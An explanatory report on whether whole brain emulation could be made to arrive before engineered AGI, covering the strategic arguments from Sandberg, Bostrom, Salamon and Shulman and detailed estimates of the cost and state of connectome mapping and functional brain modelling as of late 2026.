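# Could whole brain emulation be made to arrive before artificial general intelligence?

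## What it would mean for emulation to come first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a mind in software by copying an existing one. Researchers would record a brain's structure in fine detail, work out how its cells respond and change, and run the result on a computer. A good enough copy would behave as the original brain does and go on learning as that brain would have. Nobody has done this for a human, or even for *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons whose connections biologists have known since 1986.

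Some people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, would like human emulations to come first. An emulation would start out with human motives, while the goals of an engineered system are hard to know. People also have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. And an emulation running faster than a living brain could use the extra time to work on making AGI safe. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, includes several of these points, along with the reply that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not survive the move into a strange digital environment. Whether emulations would be safer is a separate question from whether they could come first.

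### Emulation, simulation and engineered AGI

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f takes that state and the current input I to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its own update rule also matches f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Probably no copy of a brain could strictly meet either definition. As few as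 three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system a tiny initial difference grows until the copy no longer matches the original. But living brains function despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the copy's errors need only be smaller than that noise. The copy would then behave in a way the original might have.

A chatbot is not an emulation on this account, however human it sounds. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that large language models can finish a sentence as a person would while processing information quite differently from a brain. They belong to the rival line of work, which aims for de novo AGI, also called engineered AGI. This is human-level general ability that comes from engineering and machine learning, without using any particular brain as the template.

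Brain-inspired AI falls between the two. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, uses the older name, neuromorphic AI, for systems that borrow elements from biology without full biological realism. The border between a poor emulation and a brain-inspired AI is blurry. In a note to *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom proposes distinguishing them by whether the system reproduces the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of a particular person or a generic human. A system that reproduces neither lacks the feature that made emulation attractive.

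### From a brain to a running model

Making an emulation takes three stages: mapping the structure, finding the rules of function, and running the model.

Bostrom describes a mapping procedure that destroys the brain. A team freezes the brain or vitrifies it (cools it into a glass-like solid), cuts it into thin slices and scans the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then traces the neurons and builds a three-dimensional map of their connections.

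To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and rules for how neurons compute and how their connections change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 strategy memo, compares the map to the weights of an artificial neural network, the stored numbers that set the strength of each connection. The rules have to cover very different timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, while synapses, the junctions between neurons, strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain forms and prunes them over days and weeks. Schons explains that researchers have to fit these rules to recordings from living brains, but get the wiring from dead tissue. Collecting both kinds of data from the same animal is laborious.

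Running the model then requires a computer that can hold the map and apply the rules quickly. The Sandberg and Bostrom roadmap adds a simulated body and an environment, so the emulated brain has something to sense and act on.

None of these stages requires a theory of how a brain produces intelligence. A central hypothesis for Sandberg and Bostrom is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules for how its state changes from moment to moment, should be enough, and that thought should emerge whether or not anyone understands how. They saw this as a practical advantage over AI research, which in 2008 had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

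The hypothesis depends on scale separation, which means that fine-scale events affect large-scale ones only in aggregate. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict the growth and decay of the light without tracking each atom, but turbulent fluids lack it. If brains have it, an emulator can safely simplify below some level of detail, and if they don't, emulation may be infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most of the experts guessed that the right level lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside cells, but only experiments on small brains can settle the matter.

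### Three finishing lines

"The first human emulation" can refer to at least three different achievements, which could arrive many years apart. Writers on this subject often treat them as one event.

One possible milestone is a generic human emulation, which in Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme shows the full range of behaviour typical of our species, including a normal capacity to learn, without reproducing a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. Forecasters often mean something weaker. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, expert dates for human emulation generally refer to simulating the brain for a few seconds. Most demonstrations so far are fixed-synapse models, whose connection strengths never change. Such a model can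 react, and may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It would attract press coverage, but it would be useless as a colleague because it cannot form memories.

A personal emulation that can learn is much harder. Sandberg and Bostrom require its activity to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and they expect it to keep most of the person's memories and skills. They suggest testing this in animals by training one before the scan and checking whether the copy remembers the training. The strategic case depends heavily on this version, because a project would need to pick trustworthy people to copy, and the copies would need to stay recognisably themselves as they worked. Bostrom thinks a cruder process that produces a distorted and only roughly human mind would probably come earlier.

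To affect how people build AGI, emulations would have to be numerous enough, fast enough and early enough. A single emulation running at ordinary speed would not do it, even if it reproduced a person perfectly. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, imagined a project with a four-year lead over its nearest rival and emulations that ran a thousand times faster than living brains, which would allow four thousand years of thinking about safety. The 2026 memo estimates a top speed of only about five times real time, with each emulation needing 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At that speed, the same four-year lead would give each emulation twenty years of thought, at a cost of roughly $0.7 billion to $2.8 billion apiece. A few dozen such researchers might still be worth having, but they would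 not be the civilisation of fast thinkers that the early proposals envisaged.

### Where the proposal came from

The 2008 roadmap was about whether emulation was feasible, not how to build it before AI, and its workshop left out social and ethical questions. It proposes first developing the methods and finding the right level of detail, then building an automated pipeline and applying it to larger and larger brains, from a worm through insects or snails and mice to humans. It treats AI both as a technology that might overtake emulation and as a field that would benefit from it, listing uses in AI among the attractions of partial results. Later strategists saw this spillover into AI as a danger.

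Others soon saw emulation as a strategy for making AGI safer. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI. The poll shows only that the idea was popular in that circle.

In 2010 a contributor to an online forum argued that donors who feared badly designed AI should fund emulation. The contributor compared a world that builds an AI its best scientists believe to be friendly with one that uploads a thousand engineers, scientists, philosophers and business people. If a few of the uploads turned out to be dangerous, the contributor reasoned, the others could restrain them, whereas nobody could restrain a dangerous AI.

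Carl Shulman, who would soon work with Salamon on the question, replied in the comments that people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute thought it would probably be better to have emulations before de novo AI, though further analysis might overturn that view. But he argued that this did not necessarily make speeding up emulation the best use of the next dollar. Work on scanning and neuroscience might lead to powerful AI well before it produced an emulation. It was also unclear which path needed the earlier start. The theory for safe AI might be harder to rush than institutions for managing emulations, or those institutions might need political influence built up over decades. And if emulation gave more warning than AI, other people would prepare for it anyway, so far-sighted donors could do more good elsewhere. Another commenter asked for the best available case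 that emulations had much chance of coming before engineered machine intelligence at all.

Salamon took up that question in public the following year, in a talk on joint work with Shulman. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employed both of them when it was called the Singularity Institute, dates the talk to the AGI-11 conference in 2011 (MIRI 2014). Salamon argued that emulation would probably improve the odds, then asked whether anyone could make it come first, and called this the part "that I'm most uncertain about". Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Outsiders can't easily influence hardware progress, and imaging is well suited to automation. Computational neuroscience looked like the probable bottleneck, and funders could put more money into it. But progress in any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI, and Salamon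 did not claim to know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. Salamon ended by recommending investigation rather than a programme.

### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a fuller answer on when promoting emulation makes sense. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, the case is stronger for someone who is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent AI to the goals its makers intend. It is also stronger for someone who is relatively unworried about brain-inspired AI, a world of many competing powers, and a second transition after the first. The other favourable circumstances are expecting emulation and AI to arrive close together, and wanting superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

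Suppose a large programme could bring emulation forward by five years. It would change which technology came first only if engineered AGI would otherwise have arrived less than five years before emulation. If AGI would have arrived twenty years before, it would still arrive fifteen years before, and if emulation was going to come first anyway, the programme would only make it come sooner. Bostrom adds that emulation depends on long, visible preparatory work and so could not be imminent (in 2014 he put it at least fifteen or twenty years off), which means that a push matters mainly in futures where AI is also slow to arrive.

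If emulation came first, the world would still face a second transition, because engineered AI would eventually outperform emulations and somebody would build it. Let p₁ be the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, and p₂ the chance that the later arrival of AI does, given that the world survived the first transition. The total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. If, to use invented numbers, AI arriving first carried a 20% risk and emulation a 5% risk, putting emulation first would reduce the total risk only if p₂ were below about 15.8%, roughly a fifth less than the risk of AI arriving first. Bostrom thought emulations would probably make the AI transition safer, since fast and numerous emulations would be better placed to control an AI, but he found the total risk very unclear.

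Interest revived when AGI began to look closer. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, held a workshop chaired by Sandberg on which approaches to emulation a coordinated effort could accelerate, and whether that might bring emulation about before AGI. Shorter AGI timelines make it seem more urgent to get emulation first, but they also make Bostrom's timing condition harder to meet. According to the 2026 memo, there is essentially no overlap between the dates experts give for the two technologies.

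### Two dates and three ways to move them

The race involves two uncertain dates. T_E is when useful emulations exist in sufficient numbers, and T_A is when engineered AGI arrives. If the emulations need L years to do their work, the plan succeeds when T_E + L is earlier than T_A. An early average date for AGI does not rule out success, because AGI might be late and emulation early. But the dates are not independent, since cheaper computing and better neuroscience could bring both forward.

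A programme can try to bring emulation forward with money and better organisation, but its success depends on how much it changes the gap between the arrival of emulation and the arrival of AGI. If the work brings emulation forward by five years and its by-products bring AGI forward by three, emulation gains two years on AGI.

Another approach is to use AI for some of the work, from tracing neurons to designing experiments. In 2011, Salamon mentioned an extreme version in which a partly controlled, partial AGI produces the emulations. But the most capable tools become available just when AGI is close, which leaves little time to use them.

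The remaining option is to delay AGI through an enforced pause on more capable AI, without speeding up emulation. In principle, a pause can work however far behind emulation is. It would have to stay in force until emulation arrives, and its rules would have to allow the computing and AI tools that emulation research needs.

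## Mapping the wiring of a brain, and what it costs

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, and connectomics is the work of making such maps. Progress is easier to measure in connectomics than in the other stages of emulation. The first connectome was the roundworm's, with 302 neurons, and the largest as of late 2026 is a fly's, with 166,000. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion. How soon researchers could map a human brain depends largely on how cheaply they can repeat the same few steps on vastly more tissue.

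### From tissue to map

As the animal dies, researchers pump chemicals through its brain to fix the structure in place, then remove the brain and cut it into pieces their equipment can handle. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that samples one millimetre thick give reliable results, but that larger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

The images have to be very fine. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, so researchers usually aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres takes 500 quadrillion voxels.

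Software then aligns neighbouring images and works out which voxels belong to the same cell. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons that should be separate. Even rare mistakes add up, because one millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. People therefore proofread the result by scrolling through the images and correcting the tracing.

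If a slice of tissue tears or goes missing, the software loses track of every fibre that crossed it. According to Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, nobody had yet traced neurons through even one cubic millimetre of sliced tissue, and a whole mouse brain has about 500 times that volume.

### Electron microscopes

All the finished worm and fly connectomes were made with electron microscopes. A heavy-metal stain makes cell membranes stand out. Some microscopes then send electrons through very thin slices of the tissue. Others scan the surface of a block, and a knife or an ion beam then removes a thin layer to expose the next surface.

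The resolution is more than good enough, so the difficulty is speed. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once and reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million voxels per second, after allowing for downtime and sample changes. At 200 million, one machine images about 6.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a mouse brain takes about 80 scope-years (years of continuous imaging by one microscope). Twenty machines would need four years. Zanichelli and colleagues also extrapolate from a project already under way, and on that basis they expect a whole mouse brain to occupy 40 to 50 such microscopes for five years, or 200 to 250 scope-years.

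An advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and only a few facilities have several. The images are also grey and contain little chemical information, so they show that two neurons connect but little about which receptors are at the junction.

X-rays may eventually make the slicing unnecessary, since they penetrate tissue several millimetres thick. Bosch and colleagues used them to resolve individual synapses in 2023. But the method needs time at a synchrotron, a large and heavily oversubscribed particle accelerator, and nobody has used it at that resolution on anything close to a whole brain.

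### Swelling the tissue

Ordinary light microscopes can't distinguish details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, gets around this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak a thin section in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells evenly and carries the labelled molecules apart. Repeating the process with further gels can enlarge the tissue 16-fold or more. Details that were 20 nanometres apart are then over 300 nanometres apart, so an ordinary microscope can distinguish them.

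LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, is the best demonstration so far that light microscopy of expanded tissue can produce a connectome. They expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of the original tissue in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. Tracing software written for electron microscope images was about as accurate on these images as on good electron microscope data, though people still had to proofread the results. Coloured labels showed which synapses were excitatory or inhibitory, and revealed the direct electrical junctions between cells that electron microscopes usually miss.

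LICONN is slow, at about 17 million voxels per second. The limit comes from the microscope rather than the chemistry, so a faster microscope ought to help. ExA-SPIM, a light microscope that costs $175,000 to $250,000, records 946 million voxels per second and has scanned entire mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. But those scans were used to trace only a sparse set of labelled neurons. Even after fourfold expansion, the effective resolution was 250 by 250 by 750 nanometres, far too coarse to trace every cell. A new lens combined with up to 12-fold expansion should bring the sideways resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse for a full map. Combining LICONN's preparation with optics this fast remains a proposal.

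### Better tracing software

Automatic tracing has improved enough to change the cost of mapping a brain. Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, identifies short segments of neuron and generates many possible ways of joining them. A second network, trained on thousands of human-verified reconstructions, then processes a wider area and scores how closely each assembled shape resembles a real neuron. On high-quality electron microscope images of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made proofreading up to 84 times as productive as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed.

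PATHFINDER does not help with imaging, and it reduces human checking without eliminating it. In April 2026, Google's researchers still described verification as the most time-consuming step. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding artificial neuron shapes to the training data reduced the error rate by another 4.4%.

A second example is *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which describes software trained on proofreaders' earlier corrections and tested on the nervous system of a male fly. With the software, one proofreading procedure kept 90% of its value at 80% lower cost. The software also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, saving about four years of one person's work. Attaching them raised the share of connections on the map by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that the remaining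 errors are widely scattered.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, tries to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its method, PRISM, researchers inject a living mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. An infected neuron makes a random selection of the tags, which spread through the whole cell. Since each tag is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 usable combinations, or barcodes.

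After the animal dies, the team expands the tissue fivefold and reads the tags with antibodies, in seven rounds of staining, imaging and washing. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if a damaged slice lies between them. This makes PRISM the only one of these methods that deals directly with lost tissue.

E11's pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, and 80% of the cells in it had a unique barcode. Payne and colleagues report that software could trace a neuron eight times as far before making an error as it could in a single-colour light image of the same tissue. Drawing the boundaries between cells more accurately gave a fourfold gain, and rejoining broken pieces then doubled it. The comparison did not include the best electron microscopy data, and it covered only neurons that carried the tags. A complete connectome also needs the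 unlabelled cells, and the team still lists combining barcodes with a stain for the whole tissue as a next step.

Getting the tags into nearly every neuron is another obstacle. One of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Larger brains also need more tags. With 25 tags, about 10 million of a human brain's neurons would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, although their positions would help tell many of them apart. Because only living cells can make the proteins, a person would have to receive the viruses before death.

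### The cost of one neuron

Schons estimates that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million in total. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons gives fruit flies as the example, while the technical report gives the same figure for larval zebrafish.

The price rises again for mammals because their neurons are larger and branch more. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, and a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, from the British government's research funder, reports about 33 person-years of proofreading for the female fly brain finished in 2024. That is a little under half an hour for each of its 140,000 neurons, which agrees with the fly estimate. For the mouse, 40 hours of outsourced proofreading at $10 an hour costs $400, and a laboratory buying the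 work as a service might pay $500 to $1,000. Schons uses the top of that range, about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone.

That price is for pyramidal cells of the cortex, which are among the hardest neurons to trace. About 52 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells that should be much cheaper to trace. Multiplying the price by 70 million, which gives $70 billion, would therefore probably overstate the cost for a whole mouse brain.

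Suppose a funder will pay $1 billion for a whole connectome, including the imaging. That allows about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, or 1.2 cents for each of a human's 86 billion. Schons rounds these to $10 and $0.01. At $10 an hour, one cent buys less than four seconds of a proofreader's time, so a human map at that price would have to be made with almost no human checking. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary sheet for the technical report, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. A mouse map would then fit the budget, but a human map would still cost $86 billion.

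### Two prices for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate that a complete mouse connectome would cost between $8 billion and $22 billion and take up to 17 years. That estimate became the standard reference. In 2026 Schons wrote that, with recent advances, the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million.

Much of the newer figure comes from E11 Bio. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) predicted a 100-fold fall in cost within five years and set out which steps would have to get cheaper.

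| Step | Wellcome estimate, 2023 | Change that Payne expects |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million over five years, with 20 electron microscopes | Light microscopes and expanded tissue, at a tenth of the cost |
| Alignment and tracing | About $800 million over two years | Software that is 10 to 100 times cheaper to run |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion over 7 to 15 years | Barcodes and AI remove nearly all of it |

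With the first two changes, imaging would cost $20–30 million and tracing $8–80 million. A $100 million budget would leave between nothing and about $70 million for proofreading, so the claim depends mostly on how much human work remains.

Two separate figures for PATHFINDER give similar estimates of the time needed to proofread a whole mouse brain. Januszewski and Rieger say the 4.4% improvement from artificial neurons would save 157 person-years. If correction time is proportional to the number of errors, the full job would take about 157 ÷ 0.044, or 3,600 person-years. Schons gives PATHFINDER's proofreading rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million of them, or 3,700 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

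That is a great improvement. Wellcome's *scaling connectomics* estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, which makes the reduction about 27-fold. The headline figure is 84-fold, apparently because it starts from a baseline of around 300,000 person-years.

At $10 an hour, the remaining 7.4 million hours would cost $74 million, bringing the cost of the whole map to between roughly $100 million and $185 million. At the wages implied by Wellcome's figures, $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, proofreading alone would cost $260 million to $780 million. The $100 million claim is therefore at the optimistic end of what the published results support. Schons's essay also gives a more cautious estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for a first mouse connectome and tens of millions for later ones, assuming software has basically taken over the proofreading.

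Storage could also exceed the budget. By Payne's reading of the Wellcome report, keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a cheap project would have to compress the data as it arrives. In tests, compressing images by a factor of 128 did not harm the later tracing.

Researchers have demonstrated each of the main methods on mouse tissue, but nobody has yet combined them in a single sample. PATHFINDER used electron images, which are the expensive kind. LICONN reached the necessary resolution with light, on a piece of cortex one five-hundred-thousandth the size of a mouse brain. PRISM's barcodes worked on a piece ten times larger, but at a coarser resolution and without the whole-tissue stain. ExA-SPIM covered entire brains, but at a resolution too low for a connectome. Combining the methods may bring new problems. For example, reading the barcodes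 took seven rounds of imaging, which would use up much of the time that faster optics save. E11's schedule has also slipped a little, as it planned to publish its pilot study in early 2025 and did so that October.

### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times as fast (946 million per second against 17 million). If LICONN's sample preparation worked with optics that fast, the time would fall to about 16,000 years.

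| Imaging method | Volume per scope-year | Scope-years for a human brain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 6.3 mm³ | about 190,000 | In use on real tissue, never on a whole mammalian brain |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | 1.3 mm³ | about 900,000 | Shown on 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex |
| LICONN preparation with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM | 73 mm³ | about 16,000 | Combines two separate demonstrations |

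Imaging can be split among many microscopes, so buying more of them makes a scan faster. A one-year scan with the combined method would need 16,000 microscopes. At ExA-SPIM's price, they would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, not counting staff, chemicals or buildings. A four-year scan would need a quarter as many, at $0.7 billion to $1 billion. Even the four-year scan would therefore use most or all of a $1 billion budget. A five-year scan with electron microscopes would need 38,000 of them, which would cost $19 billion to $380 billion in total.

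These totals are for a single pass. If the project had to stain and image every piece of tissue several times, to read barcodes or identify receptors, the scope-years would increase in proportion. Expanding a 1.2-litre brain 16-fold in each direction would also produce almost 5,000 litres of gel, which technicians or robots would have to prepare from thin sections without losing any tissue.

The data would be large but manageable. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a human brain imaged at 10 nanometres contains about 1.2 zettavoxels (1.2 billion trillion voxels). At two bytes each, that is 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025. Compressing the data 128-fold would reduce it to around 19 exabytes, which the largest data centre operators could store. Collecting it over a year would produce about 5 terabits per second after compression, far less than physicists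 already handle at the Large Hadron Collider.

Proofreading is much harder at this scale. At PATHFINDER's current rate on mouse tissue, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years, and would cost about $180 billion even at $10 an hour. The software brings a mouse connectome almost within reach, but it would have to improve at least another hundredfold to bring the cost of checking a human one down to $1 billion or $2 billion. That improvement may come quickly, since every corrected neuron becomes training data for the next model, and many people in the field expect to solve proofreading soon. Slicing, swelling and imaging are less likely to improve as fast because they depend on chemistry and machinery.

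### What researchers had mapped by late 2026

The largest finished map is of a male fruit fly. It appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, after a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and covers the brain, the optic lobes and the nerve cord, which corresponds to a spinal cord. According to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, it is the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system. Biologists also have maps of female flies, so they can begin to compare individuals. Progress has been fairly quick for the field. The record in 2020 was half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons.

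The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete wiring map. Its brain is small enough to image whole, and automatic tracing is done. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. In September, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread version as upcoming, although Google had released a preliminary dataset that combines structure and neural activity from the same fish.

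No mammal's brain is close to being completely mapped. The best-known mouse dataset, from the MICrONS consortium, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Software found 523 million synapses in it, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had proofread around 100 of them.

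The main attempt to go further is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. One of its centres, led by the Allen Institute, plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two 91-beam electron microscopes. That is ten times the MICrONS volume and about 2% of a mouse brain. A second project, led from Harvard with a budget of $33 million, set out to reconstruct another 10 cubic millimetres in the hippocampus. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted its funding in early 2025, though the technical work appears to have continued without NIH support.

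Google reported in April 2026 that it had recently begun mapping a small section of mouse brain, and in September it still listed that map among its upcoming projects. According to Schons, the NIH programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. A thirtieth of a mouse brain is about 17 cubic millimetres, or 1/70,000 of the volume of a human brain.

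## Turning a wiring map into a brain that works and learns

To emulate a brain, a computer needs a functional model as well as a connectome. The model consists of the rules and numbers that determine how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with use. Electron microscope images supply few of these. The cost of this stage is much harder to estimate than the cost of mapping, and how to model learning is probably the largest uncertainty in the plan.

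### What the map leaves out

One of the simplest models of a neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Signals from other neurons raise the cell's voltage, which then leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this model to a fly's brain, using two equations for each neuron:

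dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage, g is the incoming input, V₀ is the resting level of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neighbouring neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, upwards if the neighbour excites and downwards if it inhibits. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

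The connectome supplies only the number of synapses. Software predicts from the images whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues set the value of 0.275 millivolts per synapse themselves and took the other numbers from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. They used the same numbers for all 127,400 cells.

Real neurons differ from one another, and more realistic models need more parameters. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane, and multi-compartment models calculate the voltage separately in different parts of the cell. Each synapse also has its own delay, strength and rate of decay. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that even for the roundworm, only some of these values are available for large parts of the nervous system.

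### From milliseconds to weeks

Biologists best understand how a neuron responds in the first milliseconds after it receives a signal. They have had equations for this response for decades and have checked them against recordings, but they don't know how much of the detail matters. A single voltage per neuron may be enough, or the cell's branches may do calculations of their own that only a multi-compartment model can reproduce.

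A recently active synapse becomes stronger or weaker for hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. Standard equations also describe this change, but researchers have tested them less thoroughly.

Much of learning depends on lasting changes in synaptic strength, which take minutes to hours. Under one common rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Such rules reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in set patterns, but nobody knows whether they also hold for the irregular patterns of normal brain activity.

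Over days and weeks, synapses grow and disappear. Changes on this timescale are the least understood, because they depend on which genes are active and which proteins the cell makes. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect what a brain retains, but the usual plasticity equations include none of them.

Chemical signals that travel outside the synapses complicate this. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that act over seconds to hours. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that no one would have predicted from the wiring alone.

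Drugs and brain injuries give a rough idea of how much the slow rules matter. Benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and common antidepressants change how people process emotion. Yet people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity might therefore seem normal at first, then become less like the original person over weeks or months. That would be a serious problem for a project that relied on the judgement of the people it had copied.

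### Why researchers can't just watch

Ideally, biologists would learn the rules by which synapses change by watching every synapse in a living brain. But the methods that can resolve every synapse work only on dead tissue, so each animal provides a single snapshot. Neurons in a dish allow repeated measurements, but their activity may not resemble a brain's.

Recording a whole brain's activity is also very hard. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while picking out single spikes, the brief pulses that most neurons send. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which is transparent, and about half of a worm's neurons.

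Mammal brains are much harder to record because they are large and scatter light. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when a neuron is active, has recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex, a little over 1% of the neurons in the brain. It usually takes between 1 and 30 images a second, which is too slow to pick out individual spikes in many types of neuron. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record a few thousand neurons at most. MRI covers the whole brain, but each point in the image averages over a huge number of cells.

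Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brain activity to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Mapping the wiring is slow too, but dead tissue can be stored until microscopes can image it. If researchers ever have the full wiring of a human brain, they will probably have to infer most of its activity.

### Models of a worm and a fish

The most advanced model of a whole animal is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. The team fitted five neurons to electrode recordings and set the properties of the others according to their functional group. An optimisation program then chose the properties of the synapses so that the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in real worms. The program was not constrained by what biologists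 know about each neuron's neurotransmitters.

The network drives a soft virtual body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm would. Removing the synapses or the neurons' fibres disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement, so the model depends on its structure. But it reproduces only one of the worm's many behaviours, and its connection strengths never change, whereas a living worm can learn to associate a smell with food.

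Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the error keeps falling with more data as it did in their tests, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. But a model fitted to thousands of worms isn't a copy of any individual worm, since 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

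Models of zebrafish brain activity now have a standard test, ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2025. It contains two hours of activity from over 70,000 neurons in one larval fish, whose head was held still in gel while it watched patterns of light and movement under nine sets of conditions. Models have to predict the activity that comes next. One model, which worked directly on the raw video, was trained on parts of eight conditions and tested on unseen parts of those eight and all of the ninth. It beat models that used a separate trace for each neuron when given only a short stretch of past activity, but had no clear advantage with a longer one. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

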